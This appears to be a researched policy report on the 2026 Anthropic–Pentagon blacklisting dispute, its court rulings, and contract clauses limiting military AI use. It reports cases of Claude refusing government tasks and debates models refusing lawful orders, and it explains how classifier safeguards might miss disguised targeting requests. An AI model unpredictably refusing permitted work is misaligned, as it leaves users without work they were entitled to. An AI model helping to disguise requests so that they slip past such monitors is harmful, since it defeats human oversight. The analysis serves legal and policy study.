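The Pentagon's spokesperson, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. This sounds close to Anthropic's position, but the department could change its plans or rewrite the directive without asking anyone outside the government, while changing a contractual prohibition would require both sides to agree. Parnell's "human involvement" could also mean only a commander's decision to launch, which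 would satisfy the directive but perhaps not Anthropic.

### From ultimatum to blacklisting

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language from December to early March. Lin describes the private talks as respectful. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers if it wanted to. Both sides also argued their case publicly. In January Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Hegseth said the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

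When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production for national defence, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

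Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump responded by ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon and other agencies using it would have six months to phase it out.

A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the armed forces could do any business with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have required a company that made tyres for Army lorries to stop using Claude in its accounts department.

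The formal designations, issued on 3 March under two laws, were much narrower than Hegseth's post. They covered Anthropic's role in the Pentagon's own systems and in contractors' work for the department. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department's components 180 days to remove the company's products.

Michael gave the reasons in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, and that the model might "drift" as the company introduced new data. He also objected to Anthropic's terms of service, its alleged demand for an "approval role" in operational decisions, and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Two days later, he wrote to Amodei in an email about the draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

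### Two laws against saboteurs

Congress wrote both supply-chain laws to keep compromised technology out of government systems. Each requires a written finding that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Differences between the laws affected the two cases.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Congress's concern in 2010 about attacks through global technology supply | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
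| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Risk covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other ways to "subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other ways to "manipulate" a product |
| What the Pentagon may exclude | A source of technology for national security systems | A supplier from the agency's contracts, and from subcontracts for the agency's work |
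| Notice to the supplier | Not among the steps the law lists | Required first, unless an urgent security interest justifies delay |
| Court in Anthropic's case | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Lin vacated the designation on 27 August | The panel upheld it on 25 September |

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March because the 2018 law sends challenges straight to the D.C. Circuit. That law's wording helped the Pentagon because it refers to a "person", a legal term that includes Anthropic, rather than an adversary, a label that is hard to apply to an American company with a Top Secret clearance. The Pentagon still had to show that openly declared limits on a product could amount to manipulating it.

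### Judge Lin's rulings for Anthropic

On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction, which suspended the president's directive, Hegseth's directive and the designation under section 3252 while the case continued. The injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully changing suppliers.

The 59-page ruling of 27 August made the result final at that level. As Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026) of the law firm Jones Walker explain, Lin entered final judgment for Anthropic and vacated the designation, which means that it no longer had legal effect. The judgment rested on several grounds:

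- The government retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment's protection of free speech.
- It gave the company no chance to respond before punishing it, in breach of the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process.
- Anthropic did not meet section 3252's definition of a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon admitted procedural errors, which Lin found were not harmless.
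- The designation was arbitrary, and no statute let Hegseth order contractors to cut all ties with the company.
- Most of the other agencies that ended their dealings with Anthropic on the president's order acted without legal authority.

Anthropic lost its separate claim that the president's directive violated the separation of powers. Lin also ruled for agencies that had taken no relevant action or only temporary steps.

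The factual findings badly weakened Michael's memo. After Anthropic gives its models to the Pentagon or a prime contractor, it cannot access them, alter them or shut them down. A deployed model stays the same until someone replaces it with a newly trained one. The Pentagon and cloud companies test each new model before approving it for use. The government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model.

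The remaining question was whether the government could trust the company, and Lin did not believe that the government really feared sabotage. Officials kept negotiating after the designation and later discussed using Mythos, Anthropic's new model for cybersecurity work, in several agencies. News reports in April said the National Security Agency had begun deploying it.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the Pentagon

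The appeals court refused in April to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement "during an active military conflict", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. The court did not decide whether the designation was lawful.

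On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for considering Claude a risk. The majority relied less on secret sabotage than on limits that Anthropic openly builds into its models. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks and to follow a set of general principles, which it calls a constitution. These restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing work for government users. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation had also left the department unsure that the model would work when needed.

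Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not among the risks for which the statute allows blacklisting, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). On that reading, the law applies to suppliers who tamper with a product, not to those who tell the buyer what it will not do.

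The evidence of past refusals is weaker than the majority's summary suggests. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found in 2025 that Claude refused some of its prompts, but the CDC was using the ordinary commercial model, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The dispute over the military operation began when an unnamed Anthropic executive made a comment to a software vendor. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

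The majority's concern holds even without a hidden switch. Lin found that Anthropic could not interfere with a deployed model, but a model can still refuse an order because of its training. Tests before deployment would catch many such refusals, but they could not cover every request that a military staff might make in a war.

### The courts' disagreement over free speech

Both courts accepted that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's public arguments about AI safety, and that the exclusion harmed the company. They disagreed about whether the speech caused the exclusion.

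Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's reasoning for concluding that the dispute was about a contract. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a contract and tried to expand the relationship. Officials kept negotiating even after Amodei's January essay, and acted only when the company finally rejected a term they considered essential.

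Lin drew the opposite conclusion from much of the same history. The two restrictions had been in force for about two years without anyone calling them a security risk. No one raised a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public, and the punishment came the day after Amodei's statement. Lin also required the government to show that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused quietly, while the D.C. Circuit required Anthropic to prove that its speech caused the government's actions.

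Both motives were probably present. Michael's memo lists Anthropic's conduct in the press among the reasons for the higher risk, which is hard to fit into a pure contract dispute. But Hegseth issued the ultimatum two days before Amodei's public refusal, and its condition was a contract term. The stronger evidence of punishment is Hegseth's order to contractors, which went far beyond anything needed to protect military systems.

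### What the rulings mean for a supplier's limits

Lin's ruling protects a supplier that criticises the government and requires fair procedure before a severe penalty, but it does not protect the supplier's usage policy. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", so the Pentagon could have declined to renew Anthropic's contract over the two exceptions. The D.C. Circuit went further, holding that the First Amendment did not require the department to continue a relationship it saw as a security risk.

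| Question | Position after the two rulings |
|---|---|
| Can a supplier refuse the Pentagon's terms? | Anthropic did, and neither court ordered it to sell |
| Must the Pentagon accept a supplier's limits? | No |
| Can the Pentagon keep the supplier out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it? | Yes in Anthropic's case, under section 4713 |
| Can it forbid contractors all other business with the supplier? | No, under Lin's ruling |
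| Can the government force a supplier to remove its limits? | Undecided, because it did not carry out the Defense Production Act threat |
| Is Claude reliable enough for an autonomous weapon? | Neither court decided |

Refusal can therefore cost a supplier much more than the contract under negotiation. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers by 50 to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers contacted the company because they were worried about them. A smaller company with most of its sales in defence might accept any term to avoid such losses.

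The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could also apply to other suppliers. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. CCIA is a technology trade group that backed Anthropic in court, but the concern is reasonable because commercial models commonly refuse some requests, such as instructions for making biological weapons. The majority relied on several facts together, including the failed negotiations, and it is unclear how many of them a future Secretary would need.

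### Where the appeals stand in December 2026

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the panel's reading "confers virtually unchecked power" on the Secretary over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, and that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required. The panel had rejected the complaint about procedure because the Pentagon promptly told Anthropic of its decision and then let the company contest it.

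The petition was still undecided on 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, and a rehearing might not change the result. Until the court acts, the Pentagon can continue to exclude Claude under section 4713.

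The final judgment in the California case may not settle it. The government appealed the March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, but both sides asked that court to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. In *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, Axios expected the government to appeal the August judgment as well. The usual 60-day period for doing so would have ended on 26 October, but whether the government filed an appeal is unconfirmed. Lin's judgment was still in effect when the D.C. Circuit ruled in September.

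Both outcomes can stand because they concern different laws. But the courts disagree on whether the government punished Anthropic for its speech. The Supreme Court could resolve that conflict, but it might do so without ruling on limits on the use of AI.

### The Pentagon's case against a supplier's veto

The Pentagon's central argument is that a private company should not be able to forbid a lawful use of force that the chain of command has approved. Voters elect the president and Congress, and commanders answer to both and to military law, whereas nobody elected Anthropic's executives. Amodei accepted part of this argument in the February statement, which said that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

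The department also has a practical reason to avoid suppliers' limits. Terms such as "mass surveillance" and "autonomous warfare" have uncertain boundaries, as the long argument over the directive's own definitions shows, and someone has to interpret them, perhaps during a battle. Michael said that in a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders offered to consider exceptions to their limits if the Pentagon called them in real time. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions, but a crew with a minute to stop incoming missiles would not have time to call a company for an exception.

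A further problem is that limits a company trains into a model can be harder to predict than a written clause, which a commander can at least read to learn what the supplier objects to. A model trained on general principles might refuse an order that nobody expected it to refuse. The D.C. Circuit majority called it a "deeply sobering prospect" that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and cause operations to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

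The government's lawyers argued that testing cannot remove this uncertainty. At a hearing on 30 July, they said that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would hardware, as Huamani reports in *Judge* (2026). The buyer must therefore trust an AI supplier more than it would trust a company that sells engines. But the same argument applies to whichever model replaces Claude. It is also hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's wish to use such models for every lawful purpose, since software that nobody can evaluate is especially unsuitable for weapons.

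The Pentagon would not have fully solved its problem just by not buying Claude, because other contractors had built Claude into products they sold to the department. Claude could have remained in those products after Anthropic's own contract ended. This is the best justification for a formal exclusion that covers subcontractors, but it does not justify barring those companies from using Claude in unrelated work.

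Suppliers might also set different limits. An armed force that combined models from four companies might have to follow four usage policies, any of which could change in the next negotiation. A single legal standard would be easier to teach to officers and write into software.

### Anthropic's case for its two limits

Anthropic's main argument against autonomous weapons is about reliability. Large language models sometimes produce answers that their developers did not intend, and the danger grows when they act with little human supervision. A missile launch can't be undone the way a bad summary can be discarded. Amodei told the Pentagon that the proposed limits came from knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", not from doubts about the department's expertise in conducting operations.

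Manufacturers give similar warnings about other products. If the maker of a helicopter engine says it will fail in heavy sand, a sensible army does not treat the warning as an attempt to control its desert operations. It might test the engine and decide the maker is too cautious. Similarly, Anthropic's view of its own model deserves considerable weight as evidence, but it cannot settle what risk a government should accept in war.

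A limit based on reliability would also need a test that could eventually lift it, because a model that is unfit for a weapon in 2026 might be fit two years later. Beyond reliability, Anthropic told the court that removing the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", and its objection to mass surveillance would remain even if Claude made no mistakes. The Pentagon can fairly regard these objections as policy judgements, though a company is free to make such judgements about what it sells.

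Anthropic's case relies on both a seller's freedom to decline terms and a buyer's freedom to go elsewhere. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer Kelly Dunbar argued at the May hearing that the government can choose not to buy a model that does not meet its needs. Hegseth himself said other vendors were available, and Anthropic had offered to help the government switch.

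The company also disputes that its two limits amounted to a veto. The Pentagon had accepted both in earlier terms, and Anthropic could not enforce either by technical means. Amodei wrote that the company had never objected to a particular military operation. The Pentagon's own conduct supports the company, since the department wanted to keep using Claude for up to six months after calling it a threat, which a government expecting imminent sabotage would be unlikely to want.

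### The law that neither side could point to

An early analysis in Lawfare accepted that Claude raised some concerns about a supplier's reliability, but concluded that the designation exceeded what the statute allowed. If that is right, the government used a law against sabotage because it had no law suited to a disagreement over acceptable uses. Two of the three appeals judges thought the sabotage law was broad enough, but even on their view the law only covers when the Pentagon may exclude a supplier, not which uses of AI a contract should prohibit.

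Basumallik and colleagues cite the quarrel to show how quickly events can overtake the assessment rules that Congress ordered in the fiscal 2026 defence act. They urge lawmakers to ensure that the Pentagon applies standards to AI developers "uniformly and transparently, not reactively". The act does not settle whether a general-purpose model may choose and attack a target.

A statute could resolve much of the Pentagon's objection, because elected lawmakers would set the same limit for every supplier. It could also protect Anthropic from competitors willing to accept fewer limits. For surveillance, Congress could decide how far agencies may use AI to combine records they already hold. For weapons, it could require evidence of reliability before a language model selects a target, and allow the limit to change as the evidence changes. The committees' drafts for fiscal 2027 addressed some of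 these issues.

Congress could also clarify the supply-chain laws. It could leave in place the power to remove a product that might fail in an operation, while stating that a limit the supplier disclosed before the sale is not sabotage or manipulation. The Pentagon could then exclude an unsuitable model under ordinary contract rules, with notice and a chance to reply, and would not need to label its maker a threat to national security.

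## How can a contract carry a human judgement standard?

While Anthropic fought its exclusion, other AI companies signed contracts with the Pentagon. These contracts broadly permit lawful uses, and at least two add wording about autonomous weapons. Such wording protects human judgement only if someone can detect when the Pentagon breaks it and respond. That is difficult on a classified network, where a supplier may never see how the armed forces use its model.

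### What the companies agreed in 2026

OpenAI reached its agreement on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline expired, and published some of the wording the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The company describes three "red lines": its technology must not be used to carry out mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons or make high-stakes automated decisions.

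The contract restricts weapons use less than the red line does. It lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", but not to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If no rule requires human control, the published clause does not forbid this use.

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with several companies for its classified networks. DW listed seven: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX and Reflection, a start-up that makes open-source AI. In a July letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren (U.S. Senate, 2026) counted eight, adding Oracle. According to *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push* (Curry, 2026), the department would get models from SpaceX, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, and use infrastructure from Amazon and Microsoft.

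Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI, xAI (now part of SpaceX), Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted terms similar to Google's, which allow use for "any lawful purpose". The full contracts are not public. Warren complained that the Pentagon had released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails".

The news site The Information made public some of the wording of Google's Pentagon deal. As quoted in eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*, the two sides agree that the system "should not be used for" autonomous weapons "(including target selection) without appropriate human oversight and control". But Google gets no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", and it must help adjust its safety settings when the government asks.

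Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called this "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). His reading is plausible because "should not" usually expresses an expectation, while "shall not" expresses a prohibition. Still, Google's text mentions target selection, which OpenAI's published clause on weapons does not.

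### Six ways to write a limit

A contract can combine several of the following devices.

| Device | Who can enforce it | Who can change it | How a breach could come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on a named use | The supplier | Both parties | A user reports it, or the supplier can see the records |
| All-lawful-uses clause | The supplier, but only against unlawful uses | Congress, by changing the law; both parties, by changing the clause | An investigation, a lawsuit or a leak |
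| Reference to the directive | The supplier, if it can show what the directive required | The Pentagon, unless the clause fixes a version | Approval and testing records |
| Technical safeguards, or limits on where the model runs | Whoever operates the system | Whoever controls the settings | Automatic alerts and logs |
| Right to inspect, suspend or withdraw | The supplier | Both parties | Visits by cleared staff, or audits |
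| Duties passed to subcontractors | Each company, against the party it contracts with | The parties to each contract | Reports passed along the chain |

A ban on a named use is the easiest contract term to apply. If a contract forbids the Army to let a model select targets for a weapon, the Army breaches it by connecting the model to a drone and letting the model choose a tank to attack, even if the directive allows this. A clause that permits all lawful uses sets no standard of its own, and it may not require the Army to follow the directive, because a unit can break a department policy without breaking a law.

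OpenAI's version requires lawful use to be consistent with "well-established safety and oversight protocols", which arguably include the directive. But the same sentence mentions "operational requirements", so Pentagon lawyers could argue that an urgent operation justified departing from those protocols.

A contract that refers to the directive gives both sides a text that Pentagon staff already use, with duties on testing, training and design. However, the Pentagon writes that policy and is also a party to the contract. The supplier may also be unable to find out how the Pentagon applied it, since DefenseScoop reported that officials have stayed silent about senior reviews. A supplier that relies on such a review would therefore need a clause giving its cleared staff the right to know how the Pentagon classified each weapon that uses the model, who approved it and on what conditions.

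Even a supplier that discovers a breach has limited remedies. OpenAI says it could terminate the agreement, as with any contract. But under an ordinary federal contract, a supplier usually has to keep working while a dispute is pending. If its claim succeeds, it is more likely to win money than an order to stop a military operation. Much of the evidence would be classified. Soldiers and civilians harmed by the breach are not parties to the contract and would normally have no right to enforce it.

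### Limits built into the system

OpenAI argues that its agreement is easier to enforce than a usage policy because OpenAI controls part of the system. It runs a "safety stack", the software around a model that filters or blocks requests, and uses classifiers, programs that flag forbidden uses. Its engineers and safety researchers with security clearances also work with the government. OpenAI says this arrangement will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines.

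The model runs only in the cloud, not on "edge devices" such as a computer inside a drone. OpenAI concludes that the model cannot power a fully autonomous weapon, which would need a model on board.

OpenAI's limit on where its model runs rules out a drone that relies on the model to find tanks even after an enemy jams its radio link. Without the link, the drone cannot reach a model in a distant data centre. But a drone with a working link could send pictures to the model and receive orders to attack. A model in a command centre could also choose targets for many missiles at once, and much of the targeting software that CSIS wants the directive to cover could run in the cloud. Where the model runs is only loosely related to whether a person makes the decision.

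The classifiers would also have trouble recognising some breaches. A request to pick a vehicle and fire at it is fairly easy to spot. But a request to rank 200 vehicles by threat could be worded identically whether it came from an officer who will study the list for an hour or from a program that sends the first entry straight to a missile. To tell the difference, OpenAI's staff would need to see what happened after the model answered, and the published terms do not specify whether they can.

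The power to change the safeguards matters as much as the safeguards themselves. OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, so it could add a filter if it discovered a dangerous use. Google has to help loosen its filters if the government asks, so its safeguards offer much less protection against a use that the Pentagon wants and Google opposes.

### What NSPM-11 requires from suppliers

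About three months after OpenAI signed its agreement, the president signed NSPM-11, a White House memorandum meant to deny suppliers "the capability to prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system the armed forces depend on. A filter that OpenAI runs and updates can prevent some uses, so the company's safeguards may conflict with the policy.

The memorandum also forbids companies to "materially modify without Federal Government knowledge and approval" such a system, but the grammar leaves unclear what the approval condition covers. If it applies only to modifications, the Pentagon has to remove the supplier's power to block uses altogether. If it applies to everything on the list, the Pentagon could approve OpenAI's filters in advance and let the company operate them within agreed limits. It is unconfirmed whether the February terms have changed since the memorandum.

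The policy does not prevent the Pentagon from promising not to use a model for certain decisions. Because a written ban of this kind does not let the supplier disable anything, it is easier to reconcile with NSPM-11 than a remote off switch, though it is also harder for the supplier to enforce. The main obstacle to written bans is the defence secretary's separate January 2026 order to put an all-lawful-uses clause in every contract for AI services.

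The memorandum also weakens the threat to withdraw, because it directs agencies to adopt models quickly "from multiple vendors". The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, has said that avoiding dependence on one vendor was a priority, according to Tom's Hardware. If OpenAI suspended its service over a breach, the Pentagon could move the work to a competitor with looser terms. Having several suppliers protects troops from losing a tool during a war, but it also makes it easier for the Pentagon to ignore any one supplier's objections.

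Companies that enforce their limits may also risk losing contracts. Under the memorandum, agencies must end contracts with companies that show "a pattern of conduct" against its policies, even where the company is only a subcontractor. Agencies can terminate for convenience, which does not require fault by the supplier, or for default, which treats the supplier as having failed to perform and can make it liable for the cost of a replacement.

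One suspension after a clear breach would probably not amount to a pattern. But a company that blocked several uses might face termination, even if it acted each time under a clause the Pentagon had signed. Agency heads can grant exceptions for reasons such as operational needs or testing, and must report each exception to two presidential advisers within 30 days.

NSPM-11 also places duties on the government. Its AI systems must be reliable and controllable, and agencies must not use them for unlawful surveillance. However, the memorandum creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a supplier that wanted to rely on those duties would need the same promises in its contract.

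### Can a supplier inspect or withdraw safely?

The government has good reasons to worry about a supplier's power over a deployed model. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) describes several ways a supplier can limit a state's choices without giving an order. The supplier can train refusals into the model, change the model in an update or threaten to withdraw it. It may also hold the only information that explains why the model refused a request.

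Wei and Shu propose that the state should control the choice of model version, the records of its use and the final approval of any action. Their test for buyers is whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy or withdrew. The paper is purely conceptual, but the test is sensible because a brigade that relies on a model to warn of incoming attacks should not lose it overnight over a contract dispute.

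Their design would also protect human judgement in one respect, because the model could only give advice, which people could reject, and nothing it produced could directly trigger an attack. A contract could require the Pentagon to build that barrier into its own software. The barrier would then apply no matter which company supplied the model, and the supplier would not need its own switch.

The difficulty is verifying compliance. If the Pentagon controls all the records, the supplier has to trust the Pentagon to report its own breaches. If the supplier can read everything, it learns about secret operations and may be drawn into arguments over individual attacks. As a compromise, a security-cleared inspector outside the unit that uses the model could review the records and tell the supplier only whether the Pentagon had kept to the limit. The contract could also let the supplier withdraw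 after a serious breach, but require it to leave the existing version running for, say, 90 days while the Pentagon found a replacement.

A company can avoid these problems by declining the work, since it then has no system to monitor. In February 2026, Google pulled out of a $100 million Pentagon prize contest for voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware. But a competitor can build the system instead, and Google's withdrawal does not limit what the Pentagon does with the Gemini models it gets under the classified agreement.

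### When another company sits in between

The armed forces often get an AI model inside another company's product. Wei and Shu note that Anthropic's models reached defence and intelligence users through a partnership with the software company Palantir, on Amazon's cloud. When a model passes through several companies, a limit on its use can be left out of one of the contracts along the way.

Suppose an AI company licenses its model to a software firm on condition that it never selects targets, and the firm builds it into a program for the Army. If the Army's contract contains no such condition, the Army does not breach it by letting the model select targets. The software firm may have broken its licence, but it cannot control what the Army does. The AI company can take action against the firm but normally has no claim against the Army.

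The limit therefore has to appear in every contract, including the Army's. Lawyers call a term that a contractor must pass on to its subcontractors a "flow-down" clause, but here the term also has to be passed up from a subcontractor to the government. A company further from the user is likely to know less about how the model is used, so each contract should specify who reports a suspected breach, to whom and how quickly.

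Standard government terms could make it easier to write a human judgement standard into a contract. Section 6602 of the fiscal 2026 defence act told the intelligence agencies to develop model contract terms on technical data rights, dependence on proprietary information and the ability of systems to work together. These terms would help an agency change supplier. The section did not require agencies to use them, as Tech Policy Press points out. Congress could use the same method to produce a standard clause on human judgement, which the model terms do not cover.

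### One clause applied to three systems

Suppose an Army contract forbids using a model to direct weapons "where department policy requires human control". OpenAI's clause is similar but also mentions law and regulation. The immediate problem with this wording is that the directive's central requirement concerns judgement, not control.

The clause covers very little if "control" means that a person must direct or approve each attack, because the directive does not require that for autonomous weapons, but it covers much more if "control" means whatever human involvement the directive requires. A court would probably prefer a reading that gave the clause some effect. Still, a supplier that wanted the broader meaning would be safer writing it into the contract than relying on a judge to read the clause that way.

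Suppose the model runs on board the drone that searches for other tanks when an enemy jams its link. Senior officials have approved the drone for open desert, with limits on time and area. On the narrow reading, the model can choose a tank without breaching the contract. The broad reading also allows this if the commander exercised the judgement the directive requires and used the drone as approved. Sending the drone to search a town could be a breach on the broad reading. The clause would then give the supplier a contractual claim when the Army broke an existing safety rule, but it would not add a new one.

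The clause is more restrictive if the Pentagon has classified the drone as semi-autonomous, because an operator must then select the target. This is the closest the policy comes to requiring human control in the ordinary sense. Letting the model select a different tank would probably be a breach on either reading. The supplier would have to know how the Pentagon had classified the drone, and a change of settings alone might turn a permitted use into a breach.

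A waiver of senior review does not remove the duty to allow appropriate human judgement over the drone, so the contract clause still applies. But senior officials may never have checked whether a commander could exercise that judgement, so the supplier has less reason to assume that its model is being used within the rules.

Basumallik and colleagues explain that the Pentagon must notify the defence committees within 30 days of a waiver. The notice must describe the weapon, give the reason for the waiver and estimate how long it will last. It must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex. The law does not require the Pentagon to send the notice to the supplier, but a contract could. The supplier would then know when to ask about testing and training, but would not learn the details of an operation.

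Suppose the model only proposes targets, ranking vehicles for staff officers who send some of the proposed targets to a missile crew. The Department of Defense directive does not cover such software, so the clause would probably not apply, even if an officer approved each proposal after two seconds.

If the missile is semi-autonomous, its operator must still select the target. A supplier could argue that an operator who accepts every proposed target without looking has not selected any of them. But the directive sets no minimum amount of attention, so the argument would be hard to win.

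A second limit in OpenAI's contract might help. It prevents the system from taking over "other high-stakes decisions" that require a person's approval under the same laws and policies, but a quick click on an "approve" button might satisfy that too. Google's wording fits this case better because it covers target selection and calls for "appropriate human oversight and control". A future contract would give more protection than either published text if it combined Google's scope with a firm "shall not" and stated what the officer had to check.

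### What happens if the Pentagon loosens the directive?

Senator Gallego warned in June 2026 that the revised directive might speed up fielding, shorten testing or reduce people's ability to exercise judgement. Suppose the Pentagon does some of this by dropping senior review for drones that attack vehicles and letting a semi-autonomous drone choose a substitute target when it loses its link. The effect on the contract would depend on which version of the directive the clause refers to.

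| System | Clause tied to the text of 25 January 2023 | Clause that follows the directive as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that passed senior review | The 2023 duties still apply, including new approvals for major changes | The looser rules apply, and a major change may need no new approval |
| Drone fielded under a waiver | The 2023 duties on judgement and testing continue | The drone may no longer need a waiver, so Congress may get no notice |
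| Semi-autonomous drone that now picks a substitute target | Likely breach, unless it gets the approvals an autonomous weapon needed in 2023 | No breach |
| Software that only proposes targets | Still outside the clause | Outside, unless the new text covers it |

A dated clause protects the supplier much better against a weaker policy, but it can be awkward to follow. If the Pentagon abolished the senior review, the officials named in the 2023 text might no longer have a procedure for approving a weapon. The Army would then have to set up an equivalent review for one supplier's model, stop using the model in that weapon or renegotiate the contract.

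Tying the clause to the 2023 directive also preserves that directive's gaps. If a new directive covered targeting software, the clause would still leave it out. The parties could solve this by comparing the two versions duty by duty and applying the stricter one each time, because a revision might strengthen testing while removing an approval. Copying the most important duties into the contract would be simpler, and nobody would have to look up the directive to know what the Army had promised.

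OpenAI says its agreement already protects against later changes to the relevant laws and policies because it refers to them "as they exist today". The published text only partly supports this. It cites the directive by its date, 25 January 2023, in a sentence about testing AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. The sentence that limits when the model can be used to direct weapons refers to "Department policy" and gives no date.

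Howard and Versweyveld (2026) conclude in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* that OpenAI's interpretation "appears to be incorrect". They rely on the published wording, 150 years of Supreme Court precedent and a leading treatise on contract law. Unpublished parts of the agreement might resolve their objection, but on the published text OpenAI's claim is stronger for testing than for human control. The parties could have removed most of the doubt by adding "as in force on the date of this agreement" to the sentence on weapons, but their amendment of 2 March dealt with surveillance instead.

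### Should limits come from contracts or from Congress?

Contracts can change much faster than laws. OpenAI and the Pentagon added their surveillance wording within three days of reaching agreement. Contracts can also be far more specific. For example, a contract can bar one version of a model from a task because tests found that it confused tractors with tanks, then allow a better version once it passes. Congress is poorly placed to make such decisions.

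Suppliers also know things about their models that lawmakers do not. A negotiated limit lets suppliers act on that knowledge before there is a law. Congress has been slow to regulate military AI, so a contract may be the only way to set a limit soon.

But a contract's protections last only as long as both sides want to keep them. The Pentagon can ask for looser terms at the next negotiation and has several suppliers to choose from. Fortune mentions the argument that Google would have faced significant legal and business risks if it had refused the all-lawful-uses wording. Under that pressure, the most permissive supplier can set the standard for everyone. Voters and lawmakers also find it hard to object to terms they cannot read.

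Some systems have no supplier that can enforce a standard. If the Pentagon runs its own copy of an open-source model, the developer may have no access to that copy and no contract covering its use. A statute could apply the same rule to that model, to OpenAI's and to one the Pentagon had built itself.

Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision of the directive, told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by passing a law that enshrines "the centrality of the human" in decisions about force. The Senate committee's draft for fiscal 2027 would have required the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Arms Control Association. That goes further than a duty to design weapons that allow such judgment. Another bill in the U.S. Congress, S. 4656, would put a definition of autonomous weapons close to the directive's into statute. If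 a contract cited a statutory definition, a change in Pentagon policy would not alter that definition, though a later act of Congress could.

A breach on a classified network is as hard to detect when it breaks a law as when it breaks a contract. The better case for legislation is that Congress can set a minimum standard that suppliers don't have to negotiate for, and can order the Pentagon to keep records and open them to cleared inspectors. Contracts could then add limits suited to each model. Congress could also require the Pentagon to publish its standard clauses on human judgement, which would reveal very little about any operation.

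## Do people exercise real judgement when machines propose targets?

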